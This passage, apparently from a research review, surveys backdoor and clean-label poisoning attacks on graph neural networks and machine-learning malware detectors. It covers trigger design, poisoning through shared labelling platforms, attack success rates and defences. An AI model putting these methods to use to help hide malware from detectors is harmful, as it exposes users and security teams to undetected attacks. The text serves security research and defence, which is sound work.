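*Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* introduced the first attack of this kind on whole graphs. The attacker generates one small random graph as the trigger. In each graph they poison, they pick some nodes at random, replace the connections among them with the trigger's connections, and change the graph's label to the target label. The poisoned graphs have little in common except the trigger, so the GNN learns to associate it with that label.

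The experiments used graphs of Bitcoin transactions, Twitter accounts and scientific collaborations, averaging 12 to 73 nodes. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training graphs with a trigger about a fifth the size of an average graph. Accuracy on ordinary graphs fell by two or three percentage points. The study also measured how often an untampered GNN gives the target label to graphs from other classes, with and without the trigger. This comparison would have been useful in GTA's Android test.

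| Trigger present in | Bitcoin | Twitter | Collaborations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graphs | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Test graphs only | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Training and test graphs | 78% | 82% | 75% |

On the Twitter dataset, nearly all of the trigger's effect comes from poisoning the training data. On the collaboration graphs, the trigger made even a GNN trained without poisoning choose the target label 52% of the time, and poisoning added only 23 points.

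The trigger can differ from graph to graph. On Twitter graphs, the attack succeeded 81% of the time with a new random trigger for each graph, and 82% with a fixed trigger of the same size and density. The trigger's position mattered much more. Success fell from 82% to 28% when the attacker placed the trigger on a densely connected group of nodes instead of randomly chosen ones, probably because a dense trigger changes little where the graph is already dense.

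In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) chose the trigger's position with GNNExplainer, a tool that estimates which parts of a graph matter most for a GNN's prediction. They also changed labels and poisoned 5% of the graphs, which represented molecules or Facebook activity. Against GIN, a common type of GNN, the attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of graphs when the trigger replaced connections among the least important nodes, and on 94% to 95% when it replaced those among the most important. Random positions worked about as well as the least important ones. Against GraphSAGE, another common type, success ranged from 64% to 82% and was highest on both datasets when the trigger was among the least important nodes. Accuracy on ordinary graphs fell by less than four percentage points in all cases.

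This would suit a malware author, who wants to keep the malicious functions unchanged and can change the rest of the app more freely.

### One label per graph or one per node

Xu and colleagues also attacked node classification, which much of this literature is about. An app detector assigns one label to each app's whole graph, whereas in node classification the GNN usually works on a single large network and computes a label for each node from that node's own vector. A standard example is Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, where the GNN has to determine each paper's subject.

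A trigger can change a prediction much more easily in node classification than in malware detection, where the model classifies a whole graph. A paper in Cora has four neighbours on average, so three new nodes attached to it would make up almost half of its immediate neighbourhood. In a call graph with 27,000 functions, the detector pools the vectors of three new functions with those of all the others. A high success rate on Cora is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on an app.

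Some findings agree across the two tasks. Xu, Abad and Picek (2023) again compared trigger positions in *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, but only for node classification and with a trigger made of changed node features. Triggers placed in the least important features generally worked better than those placed in the most important ones.

### Adding nodes instead of replacing connections

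The attacks on whole graphs described so far overwrite part of the graph, as GTA does in its general form. In *BadImplant*, the attacker leaves the original graph intact and builds the trigger from new nodes, attached by a single edge to a randomly chosen node. The attacker also plants several triggers at once, each with its own target label, and can later choose which wrong label the model outputs.

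The main tests used three triggers. For each one, the attacker took 5% of the training graphs from every class except the target class, added the trigger and changed their labels. Together the triggers affected roughly 12% to 14% of the training graphs, depending on the number of classes. The datasets were images converted to graphs (MNIST and CIFAR-10), proteins (ENZYMES) and discussions on Reddit. For comparison, the table includes a three-trigger attack that replaces connections. The ranges cover the three target labels.

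| Dataset | Average nodes | Honest model's accuracy | Success, added nodes | Accuracy drop | Success, replaced connections | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 75 | 90.6% | 99.8–99.9% | 0.1 | 2.5–78.1% | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 118 | 52.6% | 99.9% or more | 0.8 | 99.0–99.5% | 0.9 |
| ENZYMES | 33 | 59.2% | 89.0–94.1% | 3.3 | 14.0–75.5% | 34.2 |
| Reddit, 11 classes | 391 | 49.6% | 98.7–99.6% | 0.5 | 57.1–87.0% | 0.9 |
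| Reddit, 5 classes | 509 | 56.6% | 96.4–99.3% | 0.3 | 37.4–82.3% | 0.1 |

Success rates are lowest on ENZYMES, which has only 600 graphs. The 3.3-point accuracy drop there is less serious than it looks, because it corresponds to four of the 120 test graphs.

On MNIST, the replacement attack lowered the GNN's accuracy from 91% to 18%. Changing about 13% of the training graphs should not by itself have this effect, and the same attack lowered accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10. Training may have failed, in which case the comparison exaggerates the benefit of adding nodes. The Reddit results are more convincing because both methods left the GNN's ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, and adding nodes still worked much better.

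The attacker needed far less poisoning on CIFAR-10, where altering 1% of the eligible graphs for each trigger, about 400 of the 45,000 training graphs, still gave success rates above 99.7%. In a separate test at the usual 5%, a trigger of only two or three nodes succeeded at least 99% of the time. However, the attacker gave the new nodes random feature values, which may have made them easy to recognise. The Reddit graphs have no such features, and there the attacker had to make larger triggers less dense, with fewer connections per pair of nodes.

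Several target labels are of little use against a detector with only the classes "malicious" and "benign". They could matter for a GNN that sorts malware into families, since an attacker could choose which family their malware appears to belong to. For hiding malware, it is more useful that the attack only adds nodes.

### Why a correct label makes the attack harder

In all the attacks above, the attacker changes labels, which an outsider can rarely do when the labels come from VirusTotal. Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels unchanged, but the GNN can already recognise most benign apps by their ordinary features, so it is unlikely to learn a trigger added to them.

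In a simplified model, a trigger gains much more weight from malware falsely labelled benign than from ordinary benign apps. Suppose a classifier adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability p that the app is benign. With the usual logarithmic loss, each training step on an app that contains the trigger and is labelled benign raises the trigger's weight in proportion to 1 − p. Mislabelled malware might start at p = 0.02 and an ordinary benign app at p = 0.98, so the increase from the malware would be 49 times as large. A benign app that starts at p = 0.5 would produce an increase 25 times as large as the ordinary app's. An attacker who can't change labels would therefore do better to choose benign apps that the classifier rates as suspicious.

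Xu and Picek (2022), in *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, used random subgraphs as triggers on two molecule datasets, MUTAG and NCI1. At a poisoning rate of 10%, with all labels correct, the attack succeeded 85% to 98% of the time and reduced accuracy by at most 2.2 points. This early result on graphs was surprising because previous work on images had found such a simple attack ineffective. Xu and Picek's explanation is that a GNN learns several substructures that indicate a class, and adds the trigger to them even when the others are enough to classify the graph.

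Meguro, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Clean Label Backdoor Attack to Graph Neural Networks*, re-ran this attack under stricter conditions on four datasets of molecules and proteins and got success rates of only 13% to 51%. They counted a success only if the untampered GNN had classified the graph correctly, and they let the attacker poison only graphs that the attacker's own model already classified correctly.

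It is fair not to credit the attack with mistakes the GNN would have made anyway. On NCI1, where Xu and Picek had reported a success rate of about 98%, the untampered GNNs in the new tests misclassified 29% to 35% of graphs. Subtracting these would leave roughly 64% to 69%, still well above the 33% to 48% that Meguro and colleagues measured, so other differences must matter too. One may be the limit on which graphs the attacker can poison. Meguro and colleagues argue that an attack using misclassified graphs isn't truly clean-label. But those graphs have correct labels, and by the calculation above they are the most useful ones to poison, so an attacker has no reason to avoid them.

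Meguro and colleagues also designed a stronger attack, which changes the connections in each graph so that its vector moves towards that of a graph from the other class. At a poisoning rate of up to 10%, it succeeded on 49% to 73% of graphs in 15 of 16 tests and on 19% in the remaining test. Accuracy fell by less than 3.5 points, except for one drop of 7.9 points. A malware author would have trouble using this attack because it deletes connections as well as adding them, and because the attacker picks the graphs to disguise from those that their own model classifies with the least confidence. Someone who wants to hide a particular piece of malware can't choose the graph.

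Later attacks select the graphs to poison more cleverly. *Boosting clean label backdoor attacks on graph classification* (2025) treats a graph's genuine features as competing with the trigger. The attacker poisons graphs that the model classifies with low confidence or repeatedly forgets during training, because their genuine features presumably compete less with the trigger.

### Making the GNN rely on the trigger

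Working mainly on node classification, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, first examined why clean-label attacks fail. When they adapted GTA to keep correct labels, it succeeded on only 38% of nodes in Pubmed, another citation network. The random-subgraph attack reached 22%, and the best of the four methods they tried reached 71%. Raising the number of poisoned nodes from 100 to 300 changed these figures by less than one point, so a lack of poisoned data did not explain the failures.

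They then measured which nodes mattered most for the GNN's predictions on poisoned nodes in Cora. Trigger nodes made up only 12% to 42% of the three most important nodes, depending on the attack. The GNN was mostly using the genuine neighbours, as one would expect if these are enough to predict the label correctly.

Zhang and colleagues support this diagnosis with an upper limit on the probability that the attack succeeds on a node:

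P(success) ≤ 2d · exp( −n(1 − γ)² · D² / (2dS²) )

Here n is the node's number of neighbours, γ is the trigger's share of the important nodes, d is the number of features, S is the largest possible feature value, and D is the distance between the average features of the node's own class and the target class. A larger γ raises the limit, and a larger n or D lowers it. But the formula gives little information about most nodes in Cora. With Cora's 1,433 yes-or-no features, the limit falls below 100% only for nodes with at least 16 neighbours, even if the classes are as far apart as possible and γ is zero, and the average node has four neighbours. The measurements are therefore better evidence for the diagnosis than the theorem is.

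Their attack, BA-Logic, deals with the problem in two ways. The attacker selects nodes of the target class about which an ordinary GNN is uncertain, as the calculation with p would suggest. Then they train a generator to make a trigger for each node, using their own GNN as a stand-in for the victim's. The generator's loss includes the term

max(0, T − (importance of trigger nodes − importance of genuine neighbours))

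A node's importance is how strongly the score for the target class responds to small changes in that node's features. The term is zero once the trigger's importance exceeds that of the genuine neighbours by the margin T. Another term keeps the trigger's nodes similar to the node they are attached to, so they don't stand out.

On Cora, Pubmed and two larger networks, BA-Logic succeeded on 95% to 100% of test nodes, with all training labels correct. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points. On Cora, Pubmed and Flickr, the best competing method in each test succeeded on 67% to 71%. The attacker always used the same simple GNN as a stand-in for the target model, but the attack also worked on two other types of GNN. Removing the importance term greatly reduced the success rate, so the improvement did not come from better selection alone.

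Zhang and colleagues also extended BA-Logic to whole graphs, and it outperformed the attack by Meguro and colleagues on MUTAG, NCI1 and a protein dataset. This is the most relevant result for Android malware detection, but the graphs in these datasets average only 18 to 39 nodes.

### Call graphs with thousands of functions

Meguro and colleagues mention Android malware detection from call graphs as a use of GNNs, but test only on graphs of molecules and proteins. The largest graphs in the poisoning studies above are the Reddit discussions in *BadImplant*, which average 509 nodes. The call graphs in *Better Call Graphs* are about 50 times larger.

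The triggers can't simply grow in proportion to the graph. On the Reddit graphs, the attacker in *BadImplant* used triggers with a tenth as many nodes as the average graph and connected a fifth of all pairs of trigger nodes. In a call graph with 27,000 functions and 58,000 calls, that would mean adding 2,700 functions and about 730,000 calls, which no one could hide in an app. A realistic trigger would have to be a far smaller part of the graph than in nearly all of these experiments.

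Whether a GNN could learn such a small trigger from poisoned examples probably depends on how it pools the functions. A plain average would dilute five functions so much that training would have to give them extreme vectors. A maximum, as in the detector by Lo and colleagues, or a sum, as in HYDRA, wouldn't dilute them, but sums vary more from app to app, which may mask the trigger. GTA's results on working apps suggest that a GNN can respond to small changes in a call graph. But GTA's attacker trains the GNN directly and tailors each trigger, and so has much more control than an attacker who only supplies a few training apps.

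The number of apps needed is another obstacle, since poisoning 1% of a collection as large as McNdroid's would take about 8,600. Monthly updates may be easier to attack. If a developer adds 50 to 400 newly labelled apps a month, 5% of them is only 3 to 20 apps. The attacker would still have to get their apps chosen for labelling, but a developer who can label only a limited number of apps and picks those the model is unsure about would favour the apps most useful for clean-label poisoning. None of these studies tested a detector that is updated this way.

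The trigger also has to exist as code, but the attacker in these experiments worked only in the feature space and could set node features to random or optimised values. Adding nodes, as in *BadImplant*, at least leaves the app's own calls in place. BA-Logic's triggers would be harder to build because its generator produces feature vectors, and the attacker would have to write functions that match them.

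## Poisoned benign apps that keep their correct labels

Researchers who attack malware detectors have done more than the graph studies to turn triggers into working programs. In most of their experiments, the attacker adds a trigger to harmless files and submits them to a shared pool. Antivirus engines correctly label the files benign, and a developer then trains a detector on them. In the most extreme Android result, ten such apps in a training set of 220,000 hid more than 99% of the malware that a neural network would otherwise have caught. But that network takes a fixed list of features as input, and none of the detectors in these experiments is a GNN.

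### How the files reach the developer

A security company needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files to train a malware classifier, and benign software is especially hard to cover because it varies so much. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how companies supplement their data with files and labels from shared platforms such as VirusTotal. If an attacker uploads harmless files containing a trigger and companies train on them, the attacker can then release malware with the same trigger.

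Severi and colleagues doubt that an attack through a tampered pre-trained model, like GTA, would work on security companies, which they describe as risk-averse and keen to control their own model training. Two of the four researchers worked at the security company FireEye at the time, so they probably had some basis for this view.

The attacker still has to know which features the detector uses. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (2025), a survey, argues that strong assumptions about the attacker's knowledge make backdoor attacks on malware detectors less practical. Assuming that the attacker knows the features is reasonable for a detector with a published feature list, such as Drebin. A company's private feature list would be harder to guess, though it would probably include some obvious features, such as permission to read contacts.

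### Choosing features that can carry a trigger

Severi and colleagues look for good triggers with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that divides a model's score for one file among the file's features:

score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is the model's average score, and each remaining φ is the contribution of one of the M features. Positive contributions make the app look more malicious, and negative ones make it look more benign. Suppose the average score is 0 and an app scores 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% probability of malware. SHAP might attribute +2.0 to the app's permission to send text messages, −0.8 to its use of the camera and +0.3 to everything else.

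Adding up a feature's contributions over many files shows how the model generally uses that feature. Severi and colleagues turn these sums into a trigger in two ways. In the first, the attacker chooses each feature separately, picking features that strongly influence the model and giving them values that are rare or that the model treats as weak evidence either way. The poisoned files can then largely determine what the model learns about those values.

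In the second, the attacker builds a combined trigger from real benign files. They pick the feature that most makes files look benign and a common, benign-looking value for it. Then they keep only the files with that value and repeat the search on them. On Windows data, combined triggers of up to 32 features still matched hundreds or thousands of ordinary files. Triggers whose features were chosen separately matched none after three or four features, which makes them easier to spot.

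### Results on Windows, PDF and Android files

The main tests used EMBER, a dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows training files and 2,351 features per file. Severi and colleagues attacked a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees. They counted only malware that the untampered detector had caught. The triggers used 16 features against the network and 8 against the trees.

| Share of training files poisoned | Trees, separate features | Trees, combined trigger | Network, separate features | Network, combined trigger |
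|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 69% | 50% | not reported | not reported |
| 0.5% | 90% | 63% | 79% | 88% |
| 1% | 97% | 76% | 63% | 89% |
| 2% | over 99.9% | 82% | 46% | 89% |

Accuracy on ordinary files barely changed. Oddly, the separately chosen trigger worked less well on the network as the amount of poison increased.

In these tests the attacker could give any feature any value found in a benign file, but in real Windows programs, Severi and colleagues could control only 17 features. With those features and 1% of the training files poisoned, two separately chosen triggers hid 41% and 44% of malware from the trees. The combined trigger hid 17% from the trees and 15% from the network. In another test, an attacker who could only query the trees averaged 55% despite knowing less about them, so the results probably vary a good deal between runs.

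The researchers tested three defences against these realistic triggers, each of which removes suspicious files before training. The first was an isolation forest, which looks for files that are easy to separate from the rest. When the defender reduced the data to the 32 most important features, it found all 6,000 poisoned files if the attacker had chosen features separately. It also discarded 11,000 to 15,000 of the 300,000 genuine benign files. With all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. Clustering removed at least 93,000 benign files and still missed more than a third of the poisoned ones. A method based on spectral signatures found at most 962 poisoned files.

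The combined trigger was the hardest to find, but it also hid the least malware. The isolation forest found only about 200 of the 6,000 files that contained it.

Severi and colleagues also tried to insert the triggers into 100 benign and 100 malicious programs, which they then ran in a sandbox. With the trigger for the tree-based model, the insertion succeeded in 75 benign programs, and all of these still passed as benign. Only 47 malicious programs still behaved maliciously, down from 93 before the insertion. An attacker can choose which benign files to poison, but losing about half of the malware is a more serious limitation.

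The PDF test used 10,000 files and a random forest. A trigger of 30 features in 1.5% of the training data hid 79% of malware, even though bugs in the editing tool kept the trigger out of some files.

The Android test, the closest to this subject, used the original Drebin data, with 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps, and a linear classifier. The trigger was a set of 30 hardware features and permissions, which the attacker could add to an app's manifest but not remove. With 2% of the training data poisoned, roughly 2,000 apps, the trigger hid 57% of malware. Severi and colleagues applied it to feature vectors and reported no working Android apps. Antivirus engines might also flag an app that suddenly requests many more permissions, and the researchers checked that labels stayed the same only for Windows programs.

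### Four Android detectors, and a doubt about the labels

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) report a much stronger attack in *Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Based Android Malware Detectors*. It hid up to 99% of 750 malware samples with a trigger of only four features and 0.3% poisoned training data.

This may not have been a clean-label attack. Li and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker fully controls the collection or labelling of training data. But Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) write in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* that the attack relies on reversed labels, and Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) list it under label flipping in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*. Both descriptions could be right if the attacker disguises malware so well that antivirus engines label it benign, because the labels would then be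 false even though the attacker never edited them. Since a model learns a trigger much faster from malware labelled benign than from ordinary benign apps, false labels could explain why the attack needed so little poison.

Aryal and colleagues list the four detectors as Drebin, MaMaDroid, DroidAPIMiner and DroidCat. Only MaMaDroid computes its features from a static call graph. DroidAPIMiner uses the API calls that appear in the code, and DroidCat records method calls and messages between components while the app runs. None of the four is a GNN. The 99% is the study's best result and may not be MaMaDroid's.

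### Why rare features leave room for a trigger

Tian and colleagues argue that the attacker should look for nearly empty parts of the feature space, which are common in Android data. Their dataset has 275,000 apps from AndroZoo, dated 2017 to 2020, each described by 1,507 yes-or-no features. An average app has only 41 of these features, so about 97% of its entries are zeros.

In the simplified classifier from the previous section, where p is the probability that an app is benign, ordinary malware that already has the trigger feature limits how much poisoning can raise that feature's weight. Suppose an attacker adds the feature to ten benign apps with p = 0.5, and that 100 ordinary malicious apps (p = 0.02) and 100 ordinary benign apps (p = 0.98) already have it. Training on the ten poisoned apps raises the weight, but a higher weight also makes the malware with the feature look more benign,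 and training lowers the weight to reduce those errors. If the other weights stay fixed, the two effects balance at a weight of about 0.75, which raises the malware's p only from 0.02 to about 0.04.

If no other app has the feature, no training example lowers its weight. The weight can reach 3.9, which is enough to bring the same malware to p = 0.5, and training on the ten apps would still raise it further. In practice, training may stop earlier or penalise large weights, but a trigger of 16 such features can have the same effect with a weight of only about 0.24 on each.

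To find sparse features, Tian and colleagues use the variation ratio:

variation ratio = 1 − (files with the most common value) / (all files)

A feature that 99,900 of 100,000 apps lack has a ratio of 0.001. The attacker uses the rare value, here the feature's presence, as part of the trigger, and searches only values that occur in real benign files so the trigger stays plausible.

Their second idea is to poison unusual benign apps, which give the model more reason to learn the trigger. The attacker scores each benign app with a classifier trained on other apps, and computes

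p-value = (benign apps that are at least as unusual) / (all benign apps)

A p-value below 0.01 means that the app is among the most unusual 1%. This p-value is different from the probability p above. The classifier wasn't trained on the app, so it can't give the app a good score just by memorising it. Tian and colleagues tested 100 apps that had p-values below 0.01 but that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be benign, and these apps were still effective as poison.

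The next table shows the success rates against a neural network trained on the Android data, with unusual apps as poison. Ten apps are about 0.01% of the benign class. For comparison, Tian and colleagues tested Severi's combined trigger.

| Trigger | No poison | 10 apps | 100 apps | 1,000 apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare features, 4 | 0% | 47% | 92% | 99% |
| Rare features, 16 | 0% | 95% | 98% | 99.8% |
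| Rare features, 32 | under 0.1% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Severi's combined trigger, 4 | 25% | 18% | 46% | 86% |
| Severi's combined trigger, 16 | 91% | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| Severi's combined trigger, 32 | 99% | 97% | 98% | 99.5% |

The rare features have almost no effect on an untampered network, so nearly all of their success comes from the poisoning. With ten poisoned apps, four features hid less than half of the malware, so the claim that 0.01% is enough holds on Android only for larger triggers. On EMBER, where many features are counts with a very wide range of values, four features and 30 poisoned files hid more than 99% of malware, and in one test with 16 features a single poisoned file was enough.

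Severi's combined 16-feature trigger hid 91% of malware from an unpoisoned network. In this case the trigger is mainly an evasion attack, because the attacker copies features that already make apps look benign. Copying such features may also have contributed to the 57% in Severi's own Android test, though that test used a different classifier and only hardware features and permissions. When Tian and colleagues limited the attacker to another small group of features, the trigger no longer worked without poisoning.

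Poisoning poorly chosen apps can weaken an attack. When Tian and colleagues kept adding benign files that resembled the rest of their class, the attack's success rate fell. Severi and colleagues poisoned randomly selected files, which may be why more poison made one of their triggers less effective.

### From feature lists to working apps

The attacker in the last table knows the training data and the detector, and can add any feature. In a more realistic Android test, Tian and colleagues drew the poisoned apps from a separate set and used only features that describe an app's components, such as its screens and background services. Adding these features requires no new permissions. A trigger of 16 such features in 100 poisoned apps, about 0.1% of the benign class, hid more than 99.9% of malware. The attacker still knew the feature list and the type of model. The attack also transferred from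 a neural network to a linear classifier on Android, but transferred poorly to decision trees on Windows.

They also built 100 benign and 100 malicious apps containing the trigger. Some detectors ignore code that can never run, so the apps contain extra code that appears reachable in static analysis but doesn't run on the phone. All 200 worked in an emulator, and four antivirus engines still classified the benign ones as benign. This is better evidence than Severi's Android test, although an app that works in an emulator may not keep all its malicious behaviour on a phone.

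The next table compares the three studies. Severi reports poisoning rates as a share of all training files, while Tian reports them as a share of the benign class, so Tian's rates are about twice as high as they would be on Severi's scale.

| Study and detector | What the attacker knows | Poisoning rate | Malware hidden | Working files built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues: decision trees, Windows, 17 features available | Features; can query the model | 1% | 55% | Yes |
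| Severi and colleagues: random forest, PDF | Features, training data, model | 1.5% | 79% | Yes |
| Severi and colleagues: linear classifier, Android | Features and training data | 2% | 57% | No |
| Li and colleagues: four Android detectors | No access to training data | 0.3% | Up to 99% | Unclear |
| Tian and colleagues: neural network, Android, any feature | Features, training data, model | 0.01% | 47% to 99.5% | No |
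| Tian and colleagues: neural network, Android, components only | Features and model type | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | Yes |

Tian and colleagues tested eight existing defences against the realistic trigger. The isolation forest found none of the 100 poisoned apps. DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise, restored detection of triggered malware to 94–97% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 98% to about 92%. MNTD, which trains one classifier to recognise tampered versions of another, did little better than chance on the Android detectors. It had done better in *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), a study of backdoors that protect a single malware family, where it recognised about 90% of the detectors with Severi's trigger.

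The sparsity argument suggests removing rare features before training as a simpler defence. Tian and colleagues kept only the 968 Android features that occurred in at least 1% of the training apps. This barely affected ordinary accuracy, but an attack with 300 poisoned apps still hid 96% of malware. The filtering did make other defences more useful. Neural Cleanse, which had found nothing relevant before, now recovered 5 of the 16 trigger features, along with two wrong ones. Further training on correctly labelled malware with these seven features restored detection of the triggered malware to 97%.

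### Would the same attack work on call graphs?

Call graphs can also contain rare patterns. Five functions can call one another in 9,608 structurally different ways, even if none of them calls itself, and any particular complicated pattern is probably rare in real apps. HYDRA's node features include instruction counts, which vary widely, so an attacker could also write a harmless function with counts that hardly any other function has. The extra classes and code in Tian's working apps would probably add nodes and edges to the call graph too.

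MaMaDroid is somewhere in between. Its 115,600 transition probabilities form a fixed list, and most are probably zero in any one app, as in Drebin. An attacker could add calls between two packages that rarely call each other, but the probabilities for calls from one package have to add up to one, so increasing one lowers others. Li's results suggest that a backdoor can work on such features, but they don't show how a GNN would respond.

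These detectors give each rare feature in their feature list its own weights, which training can change without affecting apps that lack the feature. A GNN instead applies the same weights to every function in every app. If training changes them to respond to the trigger, it also changes how the GNN processes ordinary functions, and training then counteracts the change to reduce the resulting errors.

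The trigger's size relative to the app also matters. Adding 16 features to an average app in Tian's dataset brings the total to 57, so the trigger makes up 28% of the app's features. Sixteen functions added to a call graph of 27,000 would make up only 0.06%, and an unweighted average over all the functions would heavily dilute them.

The evidence from other detectors that learn their own features is mixed. In *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*, D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023) found that two convolutional networks did not easily learn fixed clean-label triggers, even at poisoning rates of 30% or more. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble backdooring two networks that read the raw bytes of Windows programs. With 320 poisoned files, 1% of the training data, a random trigger hid only 5% of malware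 from one network and 10% from the other.

Xin and colleagues then changed the benign files before adding the trigger, so that the detector rated them as probably malicious though they were still harmless. With the same amount of poison, the attack now hid 65% to 73% of malware from the first network, but only 14% from the second. The results for the first network varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 points over five runs. When the attacker also used a trigger optimised with an earlier method, success on the second network rose from 65% to over 99%. Resistance to a simple trigger is therefore weak evidence that a detector is safe, and the same may be true of GNNs.

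An attacker could try this on call graphs by adding harmless functions that make a benign app look suspicious to the GNN. This would work on the same principle as Tian's selection of unusual apps, but the attacker wouldn't have to find such apps first. The attacker would need access to the detector's scores, however, and Xin and colleagues allowed about 1,000 score evaluations per file. The changed files also have to keep their benign labels. In a sample of 200, an average of about 0.5 VirusTotal engines flagged each file. Most rules wouldn't count a file with so few flags as malware, but Hossain and Kamol accept an app as benign only if no engine flags it, so they would have excluded some of these files.

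## A backdoor that protects only one malware family

The attacks described so far try to hide all malware that carries the trigger. But a malware author gains nothing by protecting other authors' malware, and a backdoor that works for everyone may leave more traces in the detector. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Limin Yang and seven colleagues designed a trigger for a single malware family, a group of malicious apps that resemble one another. With about 100 correctly labelled poisoned apps in the training data, the trigger hid 98% of one family and only 23% of other malware. The detector was again a neural network that took a fixed list of features as input, not a GNN.

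### Why the trigger needs the family's own traits

When an app carries the trigger, the poisoned detector should label it benign if it is harmless or belongs to the attacker's own malware family, and malicious if it is any other malware.

The condition on other malware is new. To meet it, the trigger must fool the detector only when combined with traits that the family's apps already share.

A detector that simply adds up weighted features can meet this condition only by luck. Suppose it flags every app that scores above 0, the family's apps score 2, other malware scores 4, and the trigger subtracts 3. The family passes and the other malware doesn't. But if the scores are the other way round, any trigger strong enough to hide the family also hides the rest. A network with a hidden layer is more flexible, because one of its neurons can compute

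max(0, trigger + traits − 1)

where *trigger* and *traits* are each 1 if the app has them and 0 if not. The result is 1 only for an app that has both, so the network can lower the score of those apps alone.

A backdoor that protects only one malware family requires that the family's apps resemble each other more than they resemble other malware. For yes-or-no features, the square of the distance between two apps is the number of features in which they differ. Two Mobisec apps are on average 4.7 apart (roughly 22 differing features), while a Mobisec app is 7.3 from other malware (roughly 53). For the Youmi family, the distances are 7.9 and 8.2, so the attacker has a much smaller difference to exploit.

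All the poisoned apps are benign, so nothing in the training data shows the detector how to treat malware with the trigger. The attacker has to get the selectivity from the choice of features. They train their own copy of the detector and look for the trigger that minimises

loss = 5 · L(own family) + L(other malware) + L(benign apps) + λ · (number of trigger features)

Each L measures how far the copy's outputs for apps with the trigger are from the outputs the attacker wants. The factor of 5 prioritizes hiding the family over preventing the trigger from protecting other malware. As in GTA, the attacker alternates between improving the trigger and retraining the copy, then discards the copy and submits the poisoned apps.

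### Results for ten families

The researchers used 149,534 apps from AndroZoo, including 14,775 malicious apps from 400 families. They represented each app by 10,000 Drebin features and used a network with one hidden layer. They trained it on a random 67% of the apps, about 100,000, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% means about 100 apps. They calculated success rates using only malware that an untampered detector catches when the trigger is absent.

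| Family | Apps | Trigger features | Own family hidden | Other malware hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 34 | 20 | 97.7% | 18.3% |
| Mobisec | 48 | 20 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Adwo | 60 | 34 | 81.0% | 28.2% |
| Youmi | 65 | 26 | 80.0% | 47.6% |
| Cussul | 117 | 23 | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 23 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Anydown | 188 | 17 | 95.9% | 14.0% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 18 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
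| Airpush | 1,021 | 47 | 74.2% | 12.3% |
| Kuguo | 2,845 | 27 | 96.8% | 41.2% |

The trigger caused false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of benign apps. On apps without the trigger, the F1 score stayed between 0.912 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for an untampered detector.

The Cussul trigger also hides two thirds of other malware. Cussul's common features are common in other malware too, and a simple classifier had more trouble separating this family from the rest than it had with Mobisec or Leadbolt. The Airpush trigger instead fails to hide some Airpush apps, usually ones with many suspicious features, which a small trigger may not outweigh. When the researchers changed the weights in the loss, the trigger hid 91% of Airpush, but it also hid 42% of other malware, up from 12%.

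They also tried the attack on the 13 largest families, which make up 80% of the malware, and judged it reasonably successful on eight. For Dowgin, one of the other five, the trigger hid 98% of the family but also 85% of all other malware.

These families don't fit the motive very well. Their names come from antivirus labels, and some, such as Airpush and Leadbolt, refer to advertising networks whose code many developers build into their apps. Malware from a single author might be more uniform, which would make a selective trigger easier to find.

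### When the attacker knows less

In the main tests, the attacker had all the training data and used the same type of network as the defender. The next table shows results under conditions that were harder for the attacker. Each cell gives the percentage of the protected family that the trigger hid, followed by the percentage of other malware it hid.

| Conditions | Mobisec | Leadbolt | Tencentprotect |
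|---|---|---|---|
| All data, same type of network | 98 / 23 | 93 / 9 | 95 / 50 |
| Attacker has 20% of the data | 93 / 24 | 78 / 2 | 91 / 49 |
| Attacker has 10% of the data | 95 / 19 | 75 / 2 | 49 / 22 |
| Defender already has two thirds of the family | 100 / 24 | 88 / 34 | 89 / 52 |
| Defender uses a support vector machine, 0.1% poison | 92 / 8 | 20 / 6 | 13 / 5 |
| Same, 0.5% poison | 100 / 54 | 76 / 46 | 80 / 45 |
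| Defender uses a hardened version, 0.1% poison | 31 / 7 | 61 / 6 | 13 / 24 |
| Same, 5% poison | 98 / 71 | 95 / 62 | 88 / 72 |

Limiting the attacker's data weakened the attack slightly for Mobisec and moderately for Leadbolt. For Tencentprotect, the attack worked nearly as well with 20% of the data as with all of it, but with 10% the trigger hid only half of the family. A 10% sample contains apps from about 98 of the 400 families, so the attacker has no examples of most of the families that the trigger should not hide.

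The fourth row matters because antivirus companies often have older versions of a malware family. In the main tests, the defender apparently had no apps from the protected family. Adding some that were labelled malicious weakened the attack on two families by five to seven points.

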